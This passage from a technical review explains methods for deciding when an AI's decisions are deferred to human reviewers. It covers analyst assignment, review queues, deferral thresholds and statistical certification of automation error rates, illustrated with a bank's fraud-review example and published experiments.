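| DeCCaF | 3.40 |

DeCCaF was significantly better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs, and its expertise model was worse than chance at ranking the analysts' decisions by how likely they were to be right. The comparison with case-by-case assignment also doesn't show how much the solver contributed, because the case-by-case method used a separate model for each analyst.

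A good assignment of cases can make a better analyst look worse than a weaker one. In the two-reviewer example, reviewer 1 is better at both cases, but the best assignment leaves reviewer 1 with an error rate of 10% and reviewer 2 with 8%. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those. The bank also needs these cases for retraining, because without them it would have no data on how analysts handle the kinds of payments it doesn't normally send them.

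### FiFAR: when random assignment wins

In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) had already compared the two ways of assigning cases, using the same expertise model for both. FiFAR is a dataset of decisions by 50 simulated analysts on the same kind of account applications. It also includes capacity limits for 300 test scenarios, which differ in batch size, the share of cases that analysts can take, the number of absent analysts and the makeup of the team.

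The researchers simulated each decision by reversing the correct answer with a probability that depended on the application's details and the AI's score. They created four types of analyst. Standard analysts use about twelve details on average, while "sparse" analysts use fewer. "Agreeing" analysts rely heavily on the AI's score, and "unfair" analysts are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants.

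In each batch, the AI rejected the riskiest 5% of applications, analysts decided the next riskiest until they reached their limits, and the AI accepted the rest. The table shows the total cost of errors for three ways of dividing applications among the analysts. Each batch had 5,000 applications, half of which went to analysts, and no analyst was absent. The AI alone had a total cost of 918.

| Team | Random | Best available analyst, case by case | Whole batch at once |
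|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Agreeing | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Sparse | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Unfair | 712 | 712 | 682 |

Solving the whole batch at once was better than going case by case for four of the five teams. But random assignment beat both methods for the standard and mixed teams, including in every reported scenario with a mixed team. The researchers suggest that the history contained too few frauds to estimate which ones each analyst would miss. A solver makes errors in these estimates matter more, because it sends cases to analysts whose error rates were underestimated. The agreeing, sparse and unfair analysts followed simpler patterns, which were probably easier to learn.

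For a bank with a few dozen test results per analyst, random assignment within the team is therefore a sensible default. The bank can make exceptions for payment types where the intervals show a clear difference between analysts. Fairness matters as well as accuracy. For the mixed team in the table, random assignment treated the two age groups less equally than whole-batch assignment did. The ratio of the lower to the higher wrongful rejection rate was 0.29 under random assignment and 0.36 under whole-batch assignment, where 1 would mean equal treatment.

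Simulated analysts do not phone applicants, get tired or learn from their mistakes. Their chance of error also rises or falls steadily with each detail of the application, which may exaggerate biases against particular groups. Alves and colleagues say that a real system would need data from real experts. For experiments with *FiFAR*, Feedzai recommends the upgraded version in the journal *Scientific Data*.

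### Cases unlike those in the records

An expertise model is least reliable for new kinds of fraud, because neither the AI nor the analysts have a track record on them. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system should then switch to a different deferral policy. They choose the policy using estimates of epistemic uncertainty, while still accounting for unequal costs and capacity limits.

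Pearson (2024), in a thesis of the same title, describes two methods. One measures how densely the training data cover the region around a case and adjusts the model's probabilities so that it is less confident about unfamiliar cases. The other uses a form of conformal prediction in which a case unlike the training data can receive an empty prediction set. The system sends unfamiliar cases straight to people, without trying to predict whether they will do better than the AI. It handles familiar cases through ordinary learning to defer, as in DeCCaF. In both methods, a solver then assigns the cases within the analysts' limits.

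Both methods performed better than existing ones on fraud data, including in tests where Pearson added noise to imitate changing conditions. But the analysts were again simulated, so the tests can't show that real analysts handle unfamiliar cases better than the AI, which is the reason for sending them those cases. This is plausible if analysts can phone the customer, but doubtful if they see only the same data as the AI.

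Capacity also matters most when conditions change. If a new kind of fraud produces 300 unfamiliar payments in one night, the bank's analysts can review only 200 of them, which leaves no time for the familiar payments on which review clearly helps. The bank could reserve, say, 5 of each analyst's 20 daily reviews for unfamiliar payments and rank those payments by possible loss.

### Narrowing the answers before choosing an expert

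*No Need for Learning to Defer?* chooses experts without training a model of their expertise. When the AI's prediction set contains more than one label, the system chooses the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. It measures this by the share of past cases the expert got right, counting only cases in which both the true label and the expert's answer belong to the set.

Suppose the set for a payment contains "genuine" and "stolen card" but not "fake merchant". One analyst has an overall accuracy of 90% but got 45 of 60 past cases right when choosing between these two labels. A second has an overall accuracy of 80% but got 54 of 60 right. The payment goes to the second analyst despite the lower overall accuracy, because that analyst's mistakes mostly involve fake merchants, which the AI has already ruled out.

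The main test used small photographs that 2,571 people had labelled, 200 each. The best version was right on 99.6% of the photographs, compared with 92.4% for the AI alone and 98.9% for the most accurate person available for each photograph, chosen with hindsight.

The reported reduction in workload of up to 11 times is in the average number of photographs per person consulted, which fell to 4.3 from 49.0 when always asking the most accurate person. The total number of questions fell by only 37%, from 9,000 to 5,645. Most of the reduction per person came from spreading the work over roughly 1,300 people instead of 180. Asking a random person about every photograph gave an even lower average of 3.6, but an accuracy of only 94.9%. The 37% figure is more relevant to a bank with ten analysts, because it can't spread its work like this.

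The method sets no limit for any individual. If one analyst is best at telling genuine payments from stolen-card payments, that analyst gets every payment whose prediction set contains just those two labels. The bank could fix this by using each analyst's accuracy on the remaining labels to estimate the costs in the assignment problem.

The bank can add or remove analysts without retraining a model, which is an advantage over DeCCaF, but it still has to test the new ones. With the best-performing model, the system was less accurate than the best person when it had only about 15 examples per label for each person. If the bank wanted at least 15 examples for each of three labels and ten analysts, it would need 450 tests, or 45 working days at ten tests a day. The method also assumes that an analyst is equally good at all payments with the same label, whereas DeCCaF's expertise model can distinguish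 between those payments.

### Learning abilities while assigning cases

Wu and colleagues skip the separate testing phase and learn each decision-maker's abilities from the cases it handles. Each has a target share of all cases in the long run, such as 2% for an analyst who reviews 20 of the bank's 1,000 payments. A running counter, which starts at zero, records how far each one is above that share. After every case, the system updates it:

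new counter = old counter + (1 if this decision-maker got the case, otherwise 0) − target share

If the result is negative, the system sets it to zero. The next case goes to whoever has the highest value of

estimated accuracy on this case − η × counter

The counter replaces the price on a decision-maker's time, which the bank can't calculate in advance while it is still learning who is good at what. The constant η determines how strictly the system enforces the shares. Wu and colleagues mostly set it to 0.5, but they tested it with two decision-makers whose shares were much larger than those of an analyst at the bank. At this setting, each payment assigned to an analyst would lower that analyst's value by 0.49, and each payment assigned to someone else would restore 0.01, so the assignments would be fairly close to a fixed rota. A smaller η would let differences in ability matter more, but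 would also let an analyst go further above the target.

Wu and colleagues prove that the number of cases above the target cannot exceed A(1 + 1/η) + 2, where A is the number of decision-makers. With ten analysts, one AI and η = 0.5, the bound is 35 cases. Over a year that is negligible, but a long-run share is a poor substitute for a daily limit, because the guarantee would still allow an analyst with a target of 20 payments a day to receive 55 on one day.

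The experiments compared two ways of using the estimated abilities. One always used the best estimate. The other, Thompson sampling, drew a value at random from the range of plausible abilities, so that a decision-maker with an uncertain record would sometimes receive cases that would otherwise go elsewhere. The two methods performed about equally well, probably because the target shares ensured that everyone kept receiving cases. The result may not hold for narrow types of payment. An analyst can receive 20 payments every day without ever getting one from a fake merchant, and a bad early estimate of the analyst's ability on that type would then go uncorrected.

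On every dataset, assigning cases by estimated ability produced fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares. Having to learn those abilities still led to errors. In one test, two classifiers trained at different hospitals each classified half of the medical images from a third hospital, and the system's error rate was about 23%. A benchmark that had learned the classifiers' abilities from all the images in advance, and had no limits, had an error rate of 16%. Most of the decision-makers in these tests were AI models, although one dataset included classifications by a person.

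Wu and colleagues also tried assigning 100 cases at a time, which gave slightly fewer errors than assigning them one by one. Very large batches did worse because the system had to wait longer to learn from the results. For its overnight batch, the bank can combine the approaches by solving the assignment problem with exact daily limits and updating its estimates of the analysts' abilities as outcomes arrive. The bank's system will learn more slowly than those in the experiments, because they received the correct answers immediately after each case or batch, whereas a cardholder may take weeks to report a fraud.

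## Deciding as cases arrive, with a queue and incomplete feedback

In an overnight batch, a review used on one payment can't be used on another. When payments arrive through the day and customers wait for an answer, each review also delays later ones. Suppose the bank's analysts together finish 25 reviews an hour, or 200 in an eight-hour day, so that each review takes up 2.4 minutes of the team's time. The queue is empty at nine o'clock when the bank defers a payment, but one then builds up and doesn't clear until another 100 payments have joined it. Each of those 100 customers waits 2.4 minutes longer because of the first deferral, which adds four hours of waiting in total.

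The bank can also update its estimates as cases arrive, but it usually learns whether a block was right only if an analyst reviews the payment (the selective labels problem). Its choice of which payments to review therefore determines what data it will have for later decisions.

### How a system can stop learning

Consider payments to online gift-card shops that the AI would block. Blocking a genuine payment costs $10. If a review costs $2 in total and always gives the right answer, reviewing these payments is worthwhile when the AI is right on fewer than 80% of them. Its true accuracy is 70%, so unreviewed blocks cost an average of $3 each, and reviewing them would save an average of $1 each.

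The bank doesn't know this. It reviews the first ten such payments, and after that it reviews more only while the AI's observed accuracy is below 80%. There is a 38% chance that the AI is right on at least eight of the first ten. If that happens, the reviews stop and the bank gets no more labels. With 50 such payments a day, the bank then loses $50 a day for as long as it uses the rule, while its records show an accuracy of 80% or more.

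An unlucky start does much less harm. If the AI is right on only four of the first ten cases, the bank keeps reviewing, and the new labels pull the estimate up towards 70%. Continued reviewing tends to correct an estimate that is too low in this way, but one that is too high persists.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* shows how large a loss this can cause. The researchers tested a "greedy" rule, which relies on observed accuracy alone, in 100 runs of 100,000 maths questions each. They measured regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy for someone who knew the model's accuracy from the start, counting a wrong answer as a loss of 1. With one small language model, the rule's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. Runs that deferred fewer questions had higher regret, with a correlation between the share deferred and the regret of between −0.85 and −0.95 across nine combinations of model and dataset.

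### Weighing each review against the queue

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies both problems on social media platforms. Facebook, for example, reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. In the paper's model, at most one post arrives each period, and the AI sees its type, such as text or video. The system decides whether to keep or remove the post, whether to put it in the review queue, and which waiting post reviewers should take next. The AI's decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post and corrects any mistake.

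People would view a post of type k for ℓ(k) periods, which we call its lifetime. Let r(k) be the expected loss per period when the AI makes the better choice for that type. Suppose keeping a harmful post or removing a harmless one causes a loss of 1 per period. If half of all text posts are harmful, r is 0.5 whatever the AI does. If 95% of videos are harmful, the AI should remove them all, and r is 0.05. Without review, the expected loss on a post is r(k) × ℓ(k). With a review after d periods, it is r(k) × d, so a review prevents the most loss when it comes early in a long lifetime.

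Platforms typically send a post to review when its estimated harm lies between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that this doesn't account for how much posts of the same type vary. If every post of some type is slightly harmful, the type is close to the boundary between keeping and removing, but a reviewer would only confirm the removals. Fixed thresholds also stay the same when the queue grows or reviewers go home.

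Their alternative is called BACID, for "balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay". A post joins the queue if

β × r(k) × ℓ(k) ≥ number of type-k posts already waiting

The constant β is 1/√(Kℓ), where K is the number of types and ℓ is the longest lifetime. If text posts last 10,000 periods and videos last 1,000, β is about 0.007, and the left side is about 35 for texts and 0.35 for videos. A text therefore joins the queue if no more than 35 texts are waiting, and a video joins only if no other video is waiting. Reviewers next take the oldest post of the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed. The rule needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing, because queue length reflects both.

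A smaller β leaves too many posts unreviewed, which causes a loss of up to about 1/β per period compared with an ideal system, but increasing β lengthens the queue, which causes a loss of up to about Kβℓ. The sum of these two bounds is smallest when β = 1/√(Kℓ).

Lykouris and Weng measured regret per period against an ideal system with the same number of reviewers but no delays. They used a simple example to show why extreme policies fail. One post arrives every period, and the reviewers can finish one every two periods. The ideal system reviews half of the posts and loses rℓ/2 per period on the rest. Leaving every post to the AI loses rℓ per period, so its regret is rℓ/2. Sending every post to review makes the queue grow until most posts expire before review, and the regret is at least rℓ/6.

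Both regrets grow in proportion to the lifetime ℓ. With steady arrivals and staffing, BACID's regret is at most proportional to √(Kℓ) + K. If lifetimes become 100 times longer, this bound rises about tenfold, while the regret of the AI-only policy in the example rises a hundredfold. Lykouris and Weng proved that no deterministic policy can avoid growth of order √ℓ in every setting, so BACID is close to the best possible.

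They then simulated a platform whose staff fell from nine reviewers to two for the last fifth of every 5,000 periods. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes between 50 and 500 periods. The five policies that did not use the length of the queue did much worse, even the one that adjusted its admissions to the current arrival rates and staffing.

### Reviews that teach the model

BACID requires r(k), which a new system has to estimate. A common approach to such problems is optimism, which here means using the upper end of a confidence interval for r(k). The wider the interval for a type, the more valuable a review appears, so the system sends items of that type for review until the interval narrows.

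Lykouris and Weng found that optimism alone can fail completely. In one simulation, only texts arrived for the first 5,000 periods, and they filled the queue. Videos then made up 40% of arrivals for the next 95,000 periods. With r for videos set to 1, its highest possible value, up to eight videos could join the queue. But reviewers always took the next post from the longer queue, which was always the text queue, so they never reviewed a video. With no evidence about videos, the AI kept them all, although 95% were harmful.

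The optimistic rule estimates how much a review could reduce the loss on the post itself, and by that measure texts deserve priority. But a label for a video can also reduce the loss on later videos, which the rule doesn't count. Once the AI has learned from enough labels to remove videos, its expected loss on each one falls from 0.95 to 0.05 per period.

A modified algorithm, OLBACID, reserves some reviews for learning. For each type, it computes a confidence interval for the average harm of a post, where a positive value means that the AI should remove posts of that type. It then handles each new post as follows:

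1. If the interval extends clearly to both sides of zero, the system doesn't know whether to keep or remove such posts. The post joins a special queue, provided that this queue is empty.
2. Otherwise, the post joins the ordinary queue if the optimistic version of BACID would admit it.
3. Reviewers always take the post in the special queue first.

The special queue never holds more than one post, so learning can't use up all the reviewers' time. In the simulation, about 90 reviewed videos would be enough to establish that videos should be removed. Learning adds a term of roughly Kℓ/√T to the regret bound, where T is the number of periods, so the regret it adds per period shrinks the longer the system runs. One weakness is that texts, for which keeping and removing are equally harmful, remain candidates for the special queue. This wastes little review time here, because texts benefit from review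 anyway.

For the bank, an interval around zero corresponds to a payment type whose fraud-rate interval contains the 10% decision boundary. Checking for this was a poor way to choose which payments most needed an analyst, but it is a better way to choose which payment types need more labels, because more data could change what the AI does with every later payment of that type. The bank could keep one analyst's next slot open for such payments.

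A bank that defines types by dozens of features would have too many types to learn about each one separately. Another version of the algorithm estimates harm from features that types share, so a label for one type also improves the estimates for similar types. It also groups types that take about equally long to review and counts the waiting cases in each group. The regret bound then depends on the number of groups and features instead of the number of types.

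### KL-PBD: a threshold that moves with the queue

A post can stay online while it waits for review, but a bank has to hold a payment because it can't recall a fraudulent one after letting it through. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* uses a model that fits held payments better, in which every waiting case adds a penalty each round. At most one case arrives in each of T rounds, and a language model answers it with one of K confidence levels, such as the number of repeated answers that agree. The accuracy at level j, h(j), is unknown. The system receives feedback on whether an answer was right only if it defers the case, and only when an expert finishes the review.

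Suppose first that the accuracies are known. The marginal cost of deferral is

M = cost of a review + (expected future cost with one more case in the queue − expected future cost without it)

M depends on the number of cases waiting and the number of rounds remaining. The system calculates M backwards, starting from the cost of clearing the queue after the last round. For each earlier round, it uses the expected future costs calculated for the following round.

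Accepting an answer at level j has an expected cost of c × (1 − h(j)), where c is the cost of an error. The system should defer when this is greater than M, or equivalently when

h(j) < 1 − M/c

This is Chow's rule from 1970, with the fixed penalty for a rejection replaced by one that depends on the queue. M never falls as the queue gets longer, so the threshold never rises. Staffing has a large effect. In one simulation, raising the chance that experts finish a waiting case in a given round from 20% to 100% raised the average threshold from 0.27 to 0.875 and the share of correct answers, counting all deferred cases as correct, from 77% to 99%.

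KL-PBD is an algorithm for applying this rule when the accuracies are unknown. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly an assumed accuracy q fits an observed accuracy p:

kl(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are natural. After n labels at a level, the lower bound on its accuracy is the smallest q, no higher than p, for which

n × kl(p, q) ≤ log T + log log T

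Before the first label arrives, the bound is zero. In each round, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Add the labels from any finished reviews and recalculate the lower bounds.
2. Observe the length of the queue and the confidence level of the new case.
3. Calculate M as if the lower bounds were the true accuracies.
4. Defer the case if the lower bound for its level is below 1 − M/c, and otherwise accept the AI's answer.

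If the queue is full, the system has to accept the answer. The algorithm requires the bank to know its costs, but it can use ordinary operating records to estimate how often each confidence level occurs and how quickly experts work.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank expects 50,000 rounds and looks at payments that the AI would block, where an error costs $10. A review costs $1 of an analyst's time, and each minute of waiting costs 10 cents. If deferring a payment adds ten minutes of waiting in total, including the delay to later payments, M is $2. If it adds 40 minutes, M is $5.

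The AI has been right on 45 of 50 reviewed payments at one confidence level and on 900 of 1,000 at another. Since log T + log log T is about 13.2, the lower bounds and decisions are:

| Correct decisions | KL lower bound | M = $2, threshold 0.8 | M = $5, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 0.57 | Defer | Accept |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.84 | Accept | Accept |

The observed accuracy is 90% at both levels, and based on that alone the bank would accept both. When M is $2, it defers payments at the first level because 50 labels can't rule out an accuracy below 80%. When the backlog grows, checking whether the accuracy is that low becomes too expensive, so the bank waits until the queue is shorter. Payments at a level with even less evidence would still go to an analyst. For example, if the AI had been right on 9 of 10 payments, the lower bound would be 0.16, well below either threshold.

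The Wilson interval for 45 correct out of 50 starts at 79%, far above the KL bound of 57%. The KL bound is lower because the bank will recalculate it thousands of times, and a single bound that is too high could permanently end the reviews. For any given number of labels, the chance that the KL bound exceeds the true accuracy is at most 1/(T log T), or about 1 in 540,000.

This caution costs the bank money if the AI's true accuracy at the first level is 90%, because each review then costs $2 and prevents an expected loss of only $1. The bound reaches 0.8 after about 360 labels, so with M at $2 the bank wastes about $310 on another 310 reviews. But if the true accuracy is 75%, trusting the AI too early would cost 50 cents on each later payment, or $5,000 if 10,000 payments are still to come at that level.

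### Optimism about review and pessimism about the AI

KL-PBD uses a pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy, while the algorithms for content moderation use an optimistic estimate of the benefit of review. Both lead to more review, because a lower bound on the AI's accuracy also gives an upper bound on its error rate. In the worked example, an accuracy of at least 0.57 means an error rate of at most 0.43. At that error rate, a review could save $4.30, or $2.30 after subtracting M. Based on the observed accuracy, the review would lose $1.

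Optimism failed for videos but works here because the two queues work differently. KL-PBD doesn't control the order of reviews, and in its model reviewers eventually reach every deferred case. In the content moderation example, the system could admit a video and then leave it waiting forever behind texts. A bank that uses KL-PBD should therefore avoid priority rules that let some deferred payments wait indefinitely.

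Pessimistic estimates can occasionally reduce review. If the lower bounds on the AI's accuracy are low at every level, the algorithm predicts that many future cases will need an expert. This raises M, so the algorithm may accept a case that it would defer if it used the true accuracies. The proof has to bound this effect separately.

### How fast the regret grows

Let γ be the smallest nonzero distance between the accuracy at any level and any threshold that the best policy uses. If γ doesn't shrink as T grows, KL-PBD's total regret is of order

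K × log T / γ

Regret per case then falls almost as fast as 1/T. Without any assumption about the distance, total regret is at most of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many cases would roughly double the total and halve the regret per case. The researchers also proved that no algorithm can do much better in general.

The distance appears in the denominator because an accuracy close to the threshold is hard to tell from one on the other side. For a level δ above the threshold, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/δ². Each unnecessary review adds only c × δ to the regret, so the total is proportional to 1/δ. But when δ is tiny, even a wrong decision on every case adds little regret. Regret is therefore highest at intermediate distances. In a simulation with ten levels and 200,000 rounds, regret was 250 at a distance of 0.0025, about 1,600 at 0.019 and 235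 at 0.15.

More confidence levels mean more to learn, so the bank shouldn't divide its scores too finely. But these bounds compare KL-PBD with the best policy that uses the same levels, so regret doesn't include the loss from treating all payments in a level alike when the AI is excellent on some and poor on others.

### Experiments on maths and medical questions

The researchers tested KL-PBD on GSM8K (school maths problems), NuminaMath (competition problems) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). They used small Qwen models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The confidence level for each question came from how many of 20 answers agreed. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The queue held up to eight questions, and in each round the expert had a 35% chance of finishing one.

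The table shows average regret after 100,000 questions. KL-PBD+ is a less cautious version that replaces log T + log log T with the logarithm of the number of cases at a level divided by the number of labels. The "calibrated" rule treats the share of matching answers as the probability of being right, so 15 matches out of 20 mean a 75% chance. The last column is for a learning rule that ignores the queue when deciding whether to defer, unless the queue is full.

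| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy | Calibrated | Queue ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 224 |
| 4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 7,647 |
| 4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 7,610 |
| 0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 | 4,655 |
| 0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 | 23,600 |
| 0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 | 21,835 |

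A regret of 100 means 100 extra wrong answers in 100,000. KL-PBD beat the greedy rule in all six tests, but in two of them it did worse than treating agreement as calibrated. Agreement was a fairly good guide on the maths questions, so there was less to gain from learning. It was nearly useless on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

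The advantage of learning grows with time. Between 10,000 and 100,000 questions, the regret of the greedy and calibrated rules rose about tenfold, while that of KL-PBD and KL-PBD+ rose by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six tests, so the standard KL-PBD seems more cautious than necessary, although the bounds above apply to the standard version.

Ignoring the queue increased regret most when experts were slow. In a test with 50,000 medical questions and a 20% chance of finishing a review in each round, the rule that ignored the queue had a regret of about 10,060, compared with 66 for KL-PBD. When the expert finished every review before the next question arrived, the regrets were 158 and 113, respectively. On the school maths questions, the larger model was right about 95% of the time, so there were few reviews and rarely a queue.

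The questions came at random from a fixed collection, so the AI's accuracy at each level never changed. A bank can't assume this, and once KL-PBD stops reviewing a level, only random audits would reveal a later fall in accuracy. The bank should also discard old labels when fraud patterns change. Low regret doesn't guarantee a low error rate among unreviewed payments on any given day, especially when a long queue lowers the threshold.

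### When reviewers make mistakes

Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right and list imperfect reviewers as an open question. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* makes the same assumption, and its experiments use the datasets' correct answers as the experts' reviews. The bank's analysts make mistakes, which affects both the value of a review and the quality of the labels.

Let f be the share of reviewed payments on which an analyst corrects an error by the AI, and g the share on which an analyst overturns a correct decision. If every error costs c, the true saving per review is c × (f − g), before subtracting M. But a system that treats the analyst's decision as the truth counts every disagreement as an error by the AI, so for a yes-or-no decision it estimates the saving as c × (f + g).

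Suppose the AI and the analysts are each right on 90% of some type of payment, and their errors are independent. Analysts then correct an error on 9% of payments and introduce one on another 9%, so reviews don't reduce the number of errors. Because the analysts disagree with the AI on 18% of payments, the AI appears to be 82% accurate. With c = $10 and M = $2, the lower bound would typically take more than 10,000 labels to reach the threshold of 0.8, wasting more than $20,000 on reviews. With perfect reviewers, it would take about 360 labels. If the AI and the analysts were each right on 88% of payments, the AI would appear to be 79% accurate, and the bank would probably keep reviewing indefinitely.

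Analysts who only miss some of the AI's errors distort the rule less. If they never overturn a correct decision, g is zero, and the disagreement rate equals the share of payments that review improves. The system then chooses correctly between the AI and these analysts, although it overestimates the AI's accuracy. Analysts can miss errors when they see the AI's answer and defer to it too readily.

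Releasing a genuine blocked payment saves $10, but releasing a fraudulent one costs $90, so one wrong release cancels the savings from nine right ones. If analysts rightly release a fraction f of the blocked payments they review and wrongly release a fraction g, the true saving per payment reviewed is 10f − 90g dollars, before the cost of the review. When f is 9%, g must be below 1% for the reviews to save anything.

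Once the bank has estimated f and g from its tests of the analysts, it can replace c × (1 − h) in the rule with the top of a confidence interval for the true saving, and defer when this exceeds M. It should also check whether analysts rush and make more mistakes when the queue is long. If they do, a backlog makes reviews less useful and also raises M, so the bank should reduce deferrals more sharply than it would for the rise in M alone.

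## Limiting errors among decisions nobody reviews

So far, the bank has started from its 200 reviews and tried to use them where they save the most. It can instead set a maximum error rate for unreviewed decisions and automate only the payments for which it can show that the AI stays within that limit. This suits a bank whose regulator cares more about a guaranteed standard than about average cost. But the bank may be left with more payments than it can review.

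### Certifying a threshold

Suppose the bank will accept an error rate of at most 5% among unreviewed payments and wants to be 95% sure of meeting that limit. It finds out the correct decision for a random sample of 1,000 past payments and takes these steps:

1. Before looking at the results, choose a few candidate thresholds for the AI's confidence score.
2. For each threshold, count the sampled payments that score at least that high and the AI's errors among them.
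3. Calculate a one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were above this bound, so few errors would be very unlikely.
4. Pick the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit, because it automates the most payments.

With four thresholds, the bank can split its permitted 5% chance of a wrong conclusion into four parts of 1.25%.

| Threshold | Payments | AI's errors | Error rate | Upper bound |
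|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 8.4% |
| 0.97 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.90 | 800 | 36 | 4.5% | 6.4% |

The lowest threshold that passes is 0.95, so the AI can decide about 600 of each day's 1,000 payments. The strictest threshold fails even though the AI made no errors, because 50 payments are too few to show that the error rate is within the limit. At 0.90, the observed error rate is within the limit, but that could be luck.

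*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) applies the same procedure to medical questions about images, dividing the permitted chance equally among 100 candidate thresholds. Learn then Test, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses for comparison, doesn't divide the 5%. It tests the thresholds in order from the highest, skips any with too few cases to pass even without errors, and stops at the first failure. It also chooses 0.95 in the example, but one unlucky failure at a high threshold can end the search.

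Testing many candidates can make it harder to find one that passes. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) studied a system that silences intensive-care alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm. About 71% of the alarms in their data were false, and they required that at most 5% of the silenced alarms be genuine. When they tested 885 combinations of two thresholds, only 1 of 15 runs produced a combination that passed. When they first used separate data to choose which combinations to test, 8 runs did.

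These bounds assume independent cases. To correct for related cases, *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of cases in a cluster, weighted by cluster size, and ρ is the correlation within clusters. If the 600 payments came from cards with five payments each and ρ were 0.5, they would count as only 200 independent payments. The upper bound would then be about 6.3%, and the threshold of 0.95 would fail.

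### How many labelled cases certification takes

An AI with a true error rate of 5% would get n independent cases in a row right with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The exact binomial method therefore requires 59 error-free cases to show at least 95% accuracy with one-sided 95% confidence. The Wilson method requires 52, but an AI with a 5% error rate has a 6.9% chance of getting 52 in a row right. The exact method is the better choice if the bank has to keep the chance of passing such an AI to at most 5%.

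*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the general formula. With an error limit η and a permitted chance α of a wrong conclusion, the number of error-free cases must be at least log α / log(1 − η).

| Error limit | Exact method | Wilson method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 52 |
| 1% | 299 | 268 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 539 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,703 |

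These are minimums. Even a good AI makes some errors, so it will usually need more cases. If its true error rate is 2.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting all 59 cases right. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases give an 80% chance of passing. With a limit of 10% and a true error rate of 5%, one group needs 179 cases, and certifying fifty groups at once takes 450 cases in each. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

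The distance between the true error rate and the limit therefore matters much more than the number of groups. Merging groups can help, but it is hard to know which to merge. With the true error rates, Priye and colleagues could certify an extra 15.7% of all cases, compared with making the groups similar in size. With estimated rates, the same method gained only 0.5%. Using separate data to choose between groupings raised the gain to 6%.

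### The least expert work that delegation requires

In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) prove that no procedure can avoid this drawback. They study systems in which, over several rounds, one AI model writes an answer and another scores it and suggests corrections. Each system releases the first answer that reaches a threshold score and sends the task to a person if none does. Before deployment, experts judge a sample of the answers that would be released.

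Let α be the error limit and e the true error rate of a rule that automates enough tasks. Let δ be the permitted chance of choosing a rule that breaks the limit, and ε the permitted chance of automating too few tasks. Any method that works in all such situations needs at least this many expert evaluations:

kl(1 − ε, δ) / kl(e, α)

Here kl is the same divergence as in KL-PBD. With a 5% limit and both permitted chances set to 5%, the formula gives about 330 evaluations if the true error rate is 2.5%, and about 9,700 if it is 4.5%. The proof compares two AIs that produce identical answers and scores, one with an error rate below the limit and one above it. Running the AIs more often doesn't help distinguish them, so expert judgments are necessary.

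The upper bound, the number of evaluations that is enough for Cho and Sun's method, also grows with 1/(α − e)². Halving the distance to the limit therefore roughly quadruples the number of evaluations under either bound. The upper bound is larger when there are more score thresholds to compare, or when rules that reach the organisation's target automation rate are hard to distinguish from rules that just miss it. In simulations with a 10% limit and a target automation rate of 90%, the method needed 600 evaluations when the true error rate was 5% and 16,300 when it was 9%.

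Cho and Sun also tested the method on questions about companies' financial reports, with a 5% error limit. The benchmark's answers, corrected where necessary, stood in for expert judgments. With 1,000 evaluations, the method automated an average of only 2.5% of answers, because it approved no rule in 27 of 30 trials. With 5,000, it automated 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. An organisation would have to process roughly 20,700 questions before the AI saved as many reviews as the 5,000 evaluations used.

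A simpler rule, which released an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95, needed no expert evaluations and automated 76.9% of the questions. Its error rate was 5.7%. An organisation that could accept 6% errors might automate three times as much with this rule, but it would still need expert judgments to measure the error rate.

### A protocol that can refuse to automate

The November 2026 protocol by Qiu and colleagues certifies a group of cases for automatic acceptance and, if that fails, sends every patient to a clinician. After the AI has made a diagnosis, the same model sees only the medical evidence, without the diagnosis or the reasoning behind it. It rates on a five-level scale whether the evidence is sufficient to support a diagnosis. The protocol then has three tiers:

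1. Run the AI once per patient and find the score that separates the best-supported half of the calibration cases. Accept future cases above that score if the Wilson lower bound on accuracy in this half is at least 95%.
2. If it is not, run the AI five times per patient, rank cases by how well the runs agree, and repeat the test.
3. If that also fails, send everyone to clinicians and look for the cause.

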